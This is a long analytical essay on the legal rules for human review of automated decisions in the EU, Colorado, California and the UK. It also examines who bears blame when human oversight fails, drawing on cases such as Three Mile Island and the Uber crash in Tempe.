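The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its oversight duties only on high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. It can also qualify if its developer intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. The list includes software that filters job applications and software that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for benefits, so it covers both the retailer's hiring tool and the welfare office's system.

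Article 6 exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for an assessment that a person will make. The developer decides whether its own system qualifies and has to document that decision. Campaigners objected to the exemption while legislators were drafting the Act, because it lets a company that would rather avoid the duties decide whether they apply. However, the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work. A tool that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 therefore stays high-risk even if a recruiter makes every decision.

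Article 14 sets out the duties of the developer, which the Act calls the provider. It has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people whom the deployer puts in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
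- stop it safely.

The developer builds some of these measures into the system and tells the deployer which others to carry out. For instance, the developer can make the benefits system show the cleaner's paydays, but only the welfare office can give an assessor time to read them.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell their workers before they use a high-risk system on them. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

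The two articles require a capable overseer, but they don't require anyone to look at a particular decision. The retailer could comply with a recruiter in, on or over the loop. It could also train her well, give her full authority to overrule the tool and then set her a quota of sixty files an hour. Whether that would be unlawful depends on what counts as "necessary support", which the Act doesn't define. Applicants rejected with the tool's help can ask for an explanation of its part in the decision, but the Act gives them no right to have a person reconsider it, so they would need to rely on the GDPR for that.

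Legislators deserve credit for putting a finding from psychology into a statute, but the passage on automation bias is weak. Being aware of a bias doesn't remove it, and people may not notice it in themselves, as the clinicians in the knee-scan study didn't. The duty also falls on the developer, who isn't there when the recruiter starts to skim, and Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias. A developer might try to comply by adding a one-line warning to the manual. Requiring the deployer to measure the bias, for example with planted errors, would be more useful.

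The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The most important requirement is that they do so separately. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30 per cent of the system's false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9 per cent. If both reviewers misread the same blurred photograph, or the second can see that the first has already agreed, the figure could stay close to 30 per cent. Requiring two confirmations also rejects more true matches. If each reviewer independently rejects 10 per cent of them, together they will reject 19 per cent.

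EU or national law can set the rule aside as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the areas where a false match can do the most harm.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In 2026 an amending law postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Unlike the proposed change to Article 22, this part of the EU's Digital Omnibus has become law. A tool already on the market when the duties start will generally be exempt from them until its design changes significantly, which gives developers a reason to sell early.

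Companies had complained that they could not prepare without technical standards. The complaint was fair, because the Act's phrases, such as "effectively overseen", are too general to build to. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn them into specifications, and a developer that follows an officially recognised standard will be presumed to comply. The two bodies missed their deadline of April 2025. Their draft on oversight, prEN 18229-1, which also covers logging and transparency, was still unfinished when the Commission proposed the delay that November. Campaigners worry that industry has too much influence on the committees that write the standards. Both concerns arise from the decision to let engineers define "effective". If the standard only lists features such as a stop button, a developer could meet it with a system whose overseers catch no errors.

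### Colorado's presumption that the score counted

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, which had not yet taken effect, with SB 26-189. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the new act applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. Developers must supply documentation that includes instructions for human review, and both developers and deployers must keep records for three years.

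The act covers a system only if its output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that the output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). On its own, that test would be easy to escape. A retailer could claim that its recruiter glanced at the score but decided on other grounds, and an investigator can't see what she was thinking.

The rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026 address this by putting the burden of proof on the retailer. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. If a system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about someone, and the deployer reviews that output before or during the decision, the state presumes that the output materially influenced the decision. The wording changed after the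 Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) opened the process in August, so older summaries may be wrong.

To rebut the presumption, the deployer needs evidence about the person who made the decision. The deployer can show that she independently analysed substantial information other than the system's output, and that she had the time reasonably necessary to do so, the authority and the expertise. It can also point to a decision that departed from the output.

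Suppose the retailer has two recruiters in Denver. Both have full legal authority to choose someone other than the tool's top candidate, and both sign the same form. The first reads the applications, looks at work samples and interviews the candidates, but she also sees the tool's scores, so the state presumes that they influenced her. Judging by a very similar example in the rules, the retailer can probably rebut this presumption if it has evidence of what she did. The second recruiter hires the candidate at the top of the ranked list without looking at anything else, and the retailer can't rebut the presumption for her.

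The list of evidence describes well the conditions under which reviewers catch errors, but two items on it could cause trouble. "Time reasonably necessary" could lead to disputes over whether three minutes is enough, which a regulator could settle by measuring how long people take to make the same decision without the tool. And if departures from the tool's output count in an employer's favour, the employer has a reason to produce some. A recruiter could improve the retailer's file by occasionally passing over the top candidate for no good reason, which would harm that candidate.

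If the retailer can't rebut the presumption, it must tell each rejected applicant within 30 days what part the tool played. It must also give more information within 15 days to any applicant who asks for it. If an applicant asks for a person to review the decision, the retailer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 to finish the review, and AI "may not assist" in it.

Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* lists the act's requirements for that review. A trained person with authority to approve, change or override the decision must consider the relevant primary evidence and may not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind it. The primary evidence requirement is valuable because, in the cleaner's case, the reviewer would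 have to consider her payslips and not the system's total of her earnings.

Even so, the review may come too late for a job applicant. If the retailer rejects her on 4 January, it has until 3 February to tell her about the tool. If she asks for a review that day, it has until 20 March to finish. The other candidate will probably have been at work for weeks by then, and a finding that the tool misread her CV won't get her the job. This delay matters much less for a benefit or a loan, which the deployer can still grant in March.

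A larger gap is that the act grants a review only where it is "commercially reasonable". Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) notes that the act does not define this phrase, though PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules set out when a company may refuse a request. Some limit makes sense, because an employer with one vacancy and ten thousand applicants couldn't reopen every file. But a company that has saved money by deciding thousands of cases automatically shouldn't be able to cite the number of cases as a reason for reviewing none. The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay pressed for stronger rules overall.

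Colorado lets a deployer choose between reviewing carefully before it decides, which may take it outside the act, and accepting the duties that follow an automated decision. The second option may well be cheaper. Suppose the retailer rejects 1,000 applicants a month. Reading every file properly, at ten minutes each, would take about 167 hours. If 3 per cent of those rejected ask for a review and each review takes 45 minutes, the retailer needs under 23 hours, plus the cost of the notices. This is better for applicants than a recruiter who clicks "confirm" a thousand times, because 30 of them get a proper hearing. But the other 970 get only a letter, and Huq worries that the people who appeal are not always the ones with the best cases.

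### What business groups said about Colorado

Business groups objected to how broad the test is. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, complained that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's. It wanted the rules to presume that a general-purpose AI tool falls outside the act whenever a person keeps full authority over the decision. Under that presumption, a signature would again be enough to avoid the duty, because someone who simply approves the tool's output can still have full authority, as the recruiter who takes the top name does and the doctors at Cigna did.

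The objections about time and cost are better. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce about the October draft, Crenshaw (2026) pointed out that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs and that final rules would appear only shortly before they took effect. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but the promise did not bind him and the draft gave no examples of such violations. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months to comply after publication, a grace period or staged dates. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups at the public hearing also warned of conflicts with existing laws. A small employer that has never recorded how its managers decide would struggle to produce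 evidence by January. That is a reason to phase the duty in, but a weak argument against the presumption itself.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 he must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he sues. The act gives applicants no new right to sue, so an applicant whose request for review goes unanswered depends on the attorney general to pursue the case.

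For now, the attorney general cannot enforce the law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 law, and the US government joined the case on its side. Colorado agreed to hold off, and on 27 April 2026 the court made this binding. U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the attorney general from enforcing the law or opening an investigation. It also covers any replacement passed in the same session, including SB 26-189. xAI has 28 days after the rules are finally adopted to request a preliminary injunction. Staney reported on 3 December that enforcement was still on hold and that the rules, though adopted, were not yet final.

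The order postpones enforcement and also covers every violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes these violations as protected from penalties and investigation. If the court ruled on 1 March 2027 and let the law stand, a retailer could be investigated and penalized for ignoring a request for review on 16 March, but not for ignoring one in January.

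### California: relying on a score to dismiss someone

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 7, the first No Robo Bosses Act, in October 2025. He agreed that employers could misuse software that helps manage workers, but objected that the bill required businesses to give notice even when they used innocuous tools, and that it restricted employers' use of software too broadly. He also wanted to see first how new rules from the state's privacy agency worked. SB 947, which he signed on 30 September 2026, focuses on discipline and dismissal and takes effect on 1 July 2027.

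Compliance with SB 947 depends on what the employer relied on. If the retailer's software gives each warehouse worker a productivity score and automatically dismisses the lowest scorers, the retailer has plainly relied solely on the software. The same seems true if a manager signs each dismissal after seeing only the score, because her signature adds no information. The act's wording is better here than that of Article 22, which depends on whether a person took part. But California's courts have yet to interpret the new act, and an employer may still argue that a signature is enough.

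The retailer relies "primarily" on the score if the manager has other information but the score is the main reason for the decision. A person then has to corroborate the decision with other information. The vetoed bill gave examples of sources a reviewer might consult: supervisors' evaluations, the personnel file, the employee's work, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses. The duty is meant to uncover facts such as a supervisor's report that the worker's scanner had been broken for a week.

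If the score is only one factor among several, neither duty applies. Employers therefore have a reason to describe every score that way, and a dismissed worker may struggle to prove otherwise. A presumption like Colorado's would help the worker.

"Corroborate" is also an awkward verb because it can mean looking only for supporting evidence. Suppose the software wrongly marks 20 good workers for dismissal, and half of all personnel files contain a minor problem, such as a late arrival. A manager who looks for anything that supports the score will find it for about 10 of the 20 and dismiss them, believing the decision is justified. A drafter could avoid this by requiring the reviewer to look for evidence on both sides and hear the worker's explanation before deciding.

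The penalty of $500 per violation is too low to change employers' behaviour much by itself. If a proper investigation takes a manager two hours and her time costs $60 an hour, skipping it saves $120. An employer that cared only about the money would skip it whenever the chance of a penalty was below 24 per cent.

### California: the privacy agency's rules

The rules that Newsom wanted to try first come from the California Privacy Protection Agency, and their provisions on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover hiring, dismissal, lending, housing, education and health care. But they apply only to systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making, which Zweifel-Keegan explains as using the output to decide without human involvement. A person counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information,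 and has authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

This definition is better than a bare reference to a human decision, because a recruiter who never looks past the ranking has analysed nothing. It still demands less than Colorado's. It sets no minimum time, and "any other information" is weaker than "substantial information", because a recruiter with only a score in front of her could say that there was no other information to analyse. It also contains no presumption. The retailer can decide for itself that its recruiters are involved, and that decision might go unchecked until someone complains.

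Littler, a law firm that represents employers, advises that a company can exempt its tools from the rules entirely by making sure that people are meaningfully involved. It adds that this may not be practical when software ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs. This suggests the rules will work as intended for the most automated hiring.

Earlier drafts also covered software that substantially helped a person decide. The agency dropped that part in 2025 after businesses complained about the cost. Unions and privacy groups objected that the rules would not cover most of the tools they worried about. Their objection had merit, since most AI systems in use give advice and leave the final decision to a person.

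A business covered by the rules must let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to someone who can overturn it. Exceptions include hiring tools that only assess whether someone can do the job, provided that the tools work and don't discriminate unlawfully. The rules apply only to businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, handle the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado doesn't exempt small organisations, and it also covers non-profits.

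### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions, which have applied since February 2026, define a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. European regulators had put a similar idea into guidance, but the UK put it in the statute, which binds courts.

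In exchange, the UK relaxed the rule itself. A company may now make significant decisions automatically using most kinds of data, without needing consent, a contract or a specific law. It has to tell people about such decisions and let them make their case, get a person to intervene, and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised the position in September 2026, and the text is open to criticism on at least two points. It doesn't list conditions for "meaningful" involvement as Colorado's does, so neither a recruiter's employer nor the applicant can be sure what would satisfy the law. Ministers can also make regulations that declare particular kinds of involvement meaningful or not. Digital rights campaigners opposed that power while the bill was going through Parliament,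 because a minister could use it to approve a token check. Ministers could equally use it to set requirements for time, evidence and authority, which would address the vagueness for both employers and applicants.

Applied to the two recruiters, these laws give quite different results. SB 947 is missing from the table because it doesn't cover hiring.

| Law | She reads the files and sees the score | She takes the top name |
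|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The tool is high-risk, and the retailer owes her training, authority and support | The same |
| Colorado | The retailer can probably rebut the presumption and fall outside the act | The act applies, with notices and a review on request |
| California privacy rules | She is involved, so the rules don't apply | The rules apply, unless the retailer is too small or the hiring exception covers the tool |
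| UK | The decision isn't solely automated | It probably is, so the applicant can have a person intervene |

In three of the four rows, human review exempts the decision from the rules entirely, so the retailer gains most by claiming that review took place. The effectiveness of these laws depends on how hard that claim is to make. The AI Act avoids this problem because its duties apply no matter who decides, but for the same reason it treats careful and careless recruiters alike.

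### What a strong duty contains

The best parts of these laws would fit together. A legislator could write something like this:

> No refusal takes effect until a reviewer has examined evidence about the person other than the system's output. The reviewer must have the training, time and authority to reach a different decision, and must not lose pay or standing by doing so. For each refusal, the deployer must keep records showing that these conditions were met. A refusal without these records legally counts as an automated decision. Each year the deployer must test how many errors its reviewers correct and how many they cause, and send the results to the regulator.

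The requirement to consider evidence other than the score matters most. A reviewer who sees only a score can't do much with her authority, however well trained she is, and an inspector can check from the records whether she opened the file. Colorado's law and SB 947 both include a version of this requirement.

The burden of proof matters nearly as much, because the deployer holds all the records. The Amsterdam court reached the same result in the Uber case without a presumption, but the drivers had to sue and then appeal. Records have limits too, since a log can show that a file was open but not that anyone read it.

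None of the definitions of review above protects reviewers who disagree. They require authority, but a recruiter can have authority on paper while her manager counts how many files she processes. A regulator could check for this pressure in quotas and appraisal forms, which are usually written down.

The annual test follows Green's demand for evidence, since none of these laws makes a deployer show that its reviewers improve the result. Without a test, a company could meet every other condition of the duty and still employ reviewers who introduce more errors than they fix. The test is also the most expensive part of the duty, and a shop with six employees couldn't do it. The duty could begin at a certain number of decisions a year, or it could let small deployers rely on a test that the developer had paid for.

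Such a duty should cover only decisions where a reviewer has something to add. Examining the documents behind every refusal would take the welfare office about 670 hours a month. That is reasonable when someone could lose her home because of a mistake, but hard to justify for a refused parking permit. In minor cases the law could let the office automate decisions, as long as it tells people it is doing so, audits the results and corrects disputed facts quickly. The office would then have less reason to pay someone just to sign.

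## Deciding who answers when review fails

Even a well-designed review will miss some errors. Suppose an assessor approves the wrongful refusal of the cleaner's claim, the cleaner falls behind with her rent, and her landlord evicts her. The assessor is the obvious person to blame because her name is on the decision, even though she didn't write the software that added two wages together, design the screen that hid the paydays or decide how many claims she had to clear each day. Critics of human oversight say that required reviewers often take the blame for systems they could not control.

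### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human operator can protect an automated system by absorbing the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. People still think the technology is sound and see the operator as the problem.

One of the two main cases that Elish, an anthropologist, examines is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators had to infer its level from a tank that stayed full throughout. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident but had kept the reactor running. Yet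 within two weeks the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot disengaged and left the pilots in control, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Airbus had begun replacing this type of sensor because of icing, but this aircraft still had the old ones. American news reports focused on the pilots.

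Elish attributes this partly to how American regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s a computerised radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and patients' lawyers pursued the manufacturer. Patients' pain was the only sign the technicians had that the machine had malfunctioned. The overdoses also became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of being blamed straight after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has examined the system.

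She writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and not about legal liability. She chose famous accidents to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often operators take more than their share of the blame. The operators in both of her main cases did make serious mistakes. She objects that attention stopped with them, although designers, managers and regulators had more control over the conditions in which the operators made those mistakes.

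### The crash in Tempe

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, but she wrote before investigators had finished or prosecutors had charged anyone. The US transport safety board (NTSB) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crossing.

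| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The safety driver looks down towards her phone. |
| 5.6 | The car detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The car reclassifies her repeatedly, as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle. |
| 1.2 | The car calculates that it will hit her, and holds off braking for one second. |
| 1 | The driver looks up. |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown. |
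| 0.02 | The driver starts to steer. |

Uber's engineers had made several choices that led to this. They had not designed the software to account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to watch for them. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. The engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried about false alarms. They had programmed the car not to brake hard when doing so could no longer prevent a collision, even though it would have made the impact less severe. And they had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, whose radar might have interfered with theirs. Volvo's simulations suggested that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

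The company had also weakened human oversight. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. It filmed the drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings, usually doing so only after someone had reported a problem. Those reviews found 18 drivers breaking its phone rules in under a year. The investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked this driver's recordings.

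She streamed a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked down 34 per cent of the time, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of drivers and its failure to counter their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The board's chairman put more weight on the company, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). By law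 the board doesn't assign blame or liability.

Only the driver faced a criminal charge over the Uber self-driving car crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. In 2019 prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 they charged the driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Chiodo and colleagues say that she also bore civil liability and that Uber escaped all liability. That is overstated, because Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms.

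The Tempe crash fits Elish's idea less neatly than Three Mile Island does. The plant's operators were trying to do their job with misleading gauges, whereas the driver had a clear view of the road, working brakes and a rule against using her phone. She deserved some of the blame. But researchers had shown for decades that people watch reliable automation badly, and Uber relied on her to do it alone at night. Criminal law deals much more easily with one person's careless act than with a series of decisions that many employees made over two years, so her conviction is weak evidence of how much of the fault was hers.

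### Humanwashing

Elish allows that a crumple zone can arise by accident or on purpose. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) are more suspicious. In *Humanwashing*, they compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, and say that companies and commentators use it to make AI systems look safe without disclosing what the person in the loop does.

Their evidence is mostly about incentives. They point to the loophole in Article 22 of the GDPR and the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have excluded some systems that involved a person. They also cite Green's claim that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems.

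Article 22 does create an incentive, but the European Commission withdrew the liability proposal before it became law, so no company ever benefited from that exclusion. Wilson and colleagues also write as if the GDPR offered no protection when a human is involved in a decision, but it covers any organisation's use of personal data, however the organisation reaches its decisions. They name no company that has done what they describe, though they plan to survey and observe reviewers at work, which is the research needed to test the charge.

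Proving humanwashing requires showing that a reviewer made no difference, that her presence protected the company, and that the company put her there for that reason. The Amsterdam judgment against Uber comes closest, but it doesn't show why Uber set up its team of reviewers. Review at Cigna may also have been nominal, but a wish to save money would explain that just as well as a wish to avoid liability.

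The evidence shows that companies have a reason to employ nominal reviewers and that some reviewers probably are nominal. It doesn't show that companies do this deliberately or often. Wilson and colleagues would suspect humanwashing wherever a reviewer has no evident effect. That is too broad, because an office could train its assessors well, give them plenty of time, and still find from an honest test that they don't improve the results, without having deceived anyone.

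A legislator doesn't need to determine why a company wants a reviewer's signature. If the signature gives the company no legal advantage, the company has no reason to obtain one.

### If the reviewer answers

In their 2023 article *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated system without deciding what that person should do. Lawmakers hope to combine human and machine strengths, which the article calls the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists descended from Fitts of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The article distinguishes nine roles for the person, and treats correcting errors and bearing responsibility as separate roles. An assessor who is there only to bear responsibility can fill that role just by signing.

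Making her personally responsible might seem likely to make her more careful. It can also just make her choose the decision that is safest for her. Suppose she thinks there is a probability p that the system's refusal is wrong. If she cares only about avoiding blame, she will overrule it when

p > blame for a wrong override ÷ (blame for a wrong override + blame for a wrong approval)

If a reviewer is blamed equally for approving a wrongful refusal and for reversing a correct one, she overrules refusals that are more likely wrong than right. But approving a wrongful refusal might bring nine times as much blame, because refused claimants appeal and nobody complains about an award they shouldn't have had. She will then practise defensive overriding, reversing any refusal with more than a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If 200 refusals each have a one-in-eight chance of being wrong, she reverses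 all of them, which helps about 25 people and pays about 175 who don't qualify.

Rubber-stamping comes from the opposite imbalance. If her manager questions every override and nobody checks approvals, a wrong override may bring her nine times as much blame as a wrong approval. She will then approve a refusal that she thinks is 80 per cent likely to be wrong. She can also point to the software's recommendation to excuse a wrong approval, but has to explain a wrong override herself. Personal liability could therefore push reviewers either way, depending on which mistakes other people notice.

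Holding the assessor liable would do little for the cleaner, since an assessor on an ordinary salary can't compensate someone for an eviction. Many legal systems therefore make employers pay for harm caused by their staff's negligence. But that usually requires the employee to have been negligent, and an assessor who did her best with a misleading screen may not have been. The cleaner might then have to prove that the office itself was at fault to get anything.

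The legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta proposes a fairer test for when the reviewer is at fault. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), the test is whether the reviewer had a material capacity to control the process and whether she used it. That capacity requires access to the relevant information, an understanding of how the system works, a real possibility of contradicting it and effective power to intervene. An assessor who sees only a total of the cleaner's earnings does not meet the first condition, and the operators at Three Mile Island would not have met it either.

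The Tempe driver seems to meet all four conditions, which exposes a weakness in the test. She could see the road and brake, but Uber had given her a job in which people predictably stop paying attention. A court that applied the conditions only to the moment of the crash would miss that. Courts should also ask whether an ordinary person could have stayed as attentive as the job required for a whole shift.

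Silva Urdaneta adds that, to establish liability, the claimant must show both that oversight was poor and that it caused the harm. When the cause is uncertain, courts may compensate the claimant for a lost chance. If the eviction cost the cleaner £6,000, and a properly supported assessor would have caught the mistake 40 per cent of the time, she would receive £2,400. The tests that measure how many errors reviewers fix could supply that percentage. Under her proposal, when the reviewer lacked control, the court has to find out who controlled the conditions that mattered, rather than automatically making the deployer or the developer pay. That is sound in principle, but the cleaner would have to pay lawyers to investigate an office and a software company before she knew whom to sue.

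### If the deployer answers, whatever the reviewer did

A simpler rule would make the welfare office pay for every wrongful refusal, whether or not its assessor was careless. The office could no longer defend itself by showing that someone had approved the decision, so it would pay for review only if review prevented errors.

If the office with 10,000 claims and 50 payday errors a month owes £400 for each error it fails to correct, leaving all 50 uncorrected costs it £20,000. At £25 an hour for an assessor's time, having assessors approve every claim costs £12,500 and saves £2,000 if they catch 5 of the errors. Rechecking a sample of 400 claims costs £3,250 and has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one error. If the assessor recognises the fault and the office corrects all 50 claims, the expected saving is about £17,400. An office that has to pay for its mistakes would stop the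 mass approvals and recheck a sample.

If only one in ten people claims compensation, the office expects to pay £2,000 a month, and even the sample costs more than it saves. Many people who were wrongly refused don't know it, so private claims alone will give the deployer too little reason to look for errors. A regulator can strengthen that incentive by fining the office or requiring it to find and repay everyone affected.

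The office might also discipline the assessor whose name is on an expensive mistake, which would bring back defensive overriding. The law could prevent some of this by barring employers from recovering the money from staff, except for deliberate or reckless acts.

The rule could also penalise AI unfairly. If the office pays for the system's errors but not for those of assessors who work alone, it may keep a slow manual process that makes more errors. *The 'human exception' in AI governance* (Hardoon, 2026) argues that liability and insurance should price the risk from human decision-makers in the same way as the risk from AI. Here, the office would pay £400 for a wrongful refusal whether an assessor or the system made it. This is a better rule than one that singles out software, because the cleaner's loss is the same in either case.

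### If the developer answers

Only the developer can fix some faults. The welfare office can't rewrite the code that adds up wages, just as Uber's safety driver couldn't rewrite the code that discarded the record of where Herzberg had been. Liability gives the developer a reason to find such faults before selling the system.

It also gives the developer a reason to shift responsibility to the user. Elish describes Tesla's 2015 proposal that drivers approve each automatic lane change with the turn signal. Elon Musk said of a related feature that drivers were almost able to take their hands off the wheel but could not yet "abdicate responsibility". A company that sells benefits software could likewise require in its contract that a person verify every output, knowing that no office would buy the software if its staff had to spend twenty minutes on each claim. A court should therefore consider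 how customers can realistically use a product, not just the instructions in its manual.

EU law now holds manufacturers responsible for some kinds of harm from defective AI even when a human reviewer also made a mistake. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products put on the market after that date. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the injured person by showing that a third party's mistake contributed. If a defective diagnostic system and an inattentive doctor together injure a patient, the manufacturer can still owe the patient full compensation.

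But the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, not purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would not normally help the cleaner or someone whom the retailer's hiring tool wrongly rejected. The proposed AI Liability Directive might have helped them by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with such losses now mostly depend on national law, and Silva Urdaneta finds that Spanish and French rules on employers' liability and evidence could lead to materially different results in similar cases.

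Developer liability also has a limit, because the developer doesn't set quotas or train assessors. If the developer warned the office about irregular paydays and the office ignored the warning, the office should be liable. The split between developer and operator didn't matter in Tempe, because Uber built and ran the system.

### If a named manager answers

Financial regulators have grown doubtful about having people check each AI decision. *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported in February that companies had told the Bank of England the model was breaking down as they used more AI. By May, executives from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, considered human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage generative AI, according to *Regulators question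 human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). They thought it more important to maintain overall accountability, and wanted institutions to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process.

According to the law firm Freshfields, the FSB's recommended practices describe six forms of human oversight, including direct approval of every decision, and call for institutions to match the form to the risk. They also call for senior managers to set clear boundaries for AI use and provide enough resources.

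Britain already has a way of enforcing this. Under its Senior Managers Regime, a bank must name the executive responsible for each important part of its business. Regulators can fine or ban an executive who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their part. This puts pressure on someone who can change the quota, hire more reviewers or refuse to buy the system. A welfare office could likewise name the director who decided that three minutes was enough to review a claim.

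A director who will have to show that she took reasonable steps has an incentive to produce documentation. She may commission policies and committees that look good in an investigation, and require an assessor to sign every decision so she can say a person checked it. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans no rules specific to AI, and expects firms to manage it under existing rules and provide evidence of how they do so. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle: AI exposes senior management accountability gap*, complains that these findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. If executives don't know what counts as reasonable, they will probably put more effort into documentation and less into improvement. A regulator could reduce the problem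 by asking for results, such as how many planted errors the reviewers caught.

A manager can become a crumple zone too. If a bank names an executive as responsible but lets another department choose the system and cut her budget, she has no more control than the assessor. Silva Urdaneta's four conditions would be useful for checking her position as well. Fining or banning an executive also doesn't compensate anyone, so this rule has to be paired with one that makes the deployer pay.

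### The value of someone who can be questioned

Defenders of human review can accept most of this and still want a named person to answer for decisions, even if that person catches few errors. Elish herself grants that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines can't answer to society in a way that serves justice. The cleaner may want to ask someone why she lost her home, and a payment from the office's insurer wouldn't explain that.

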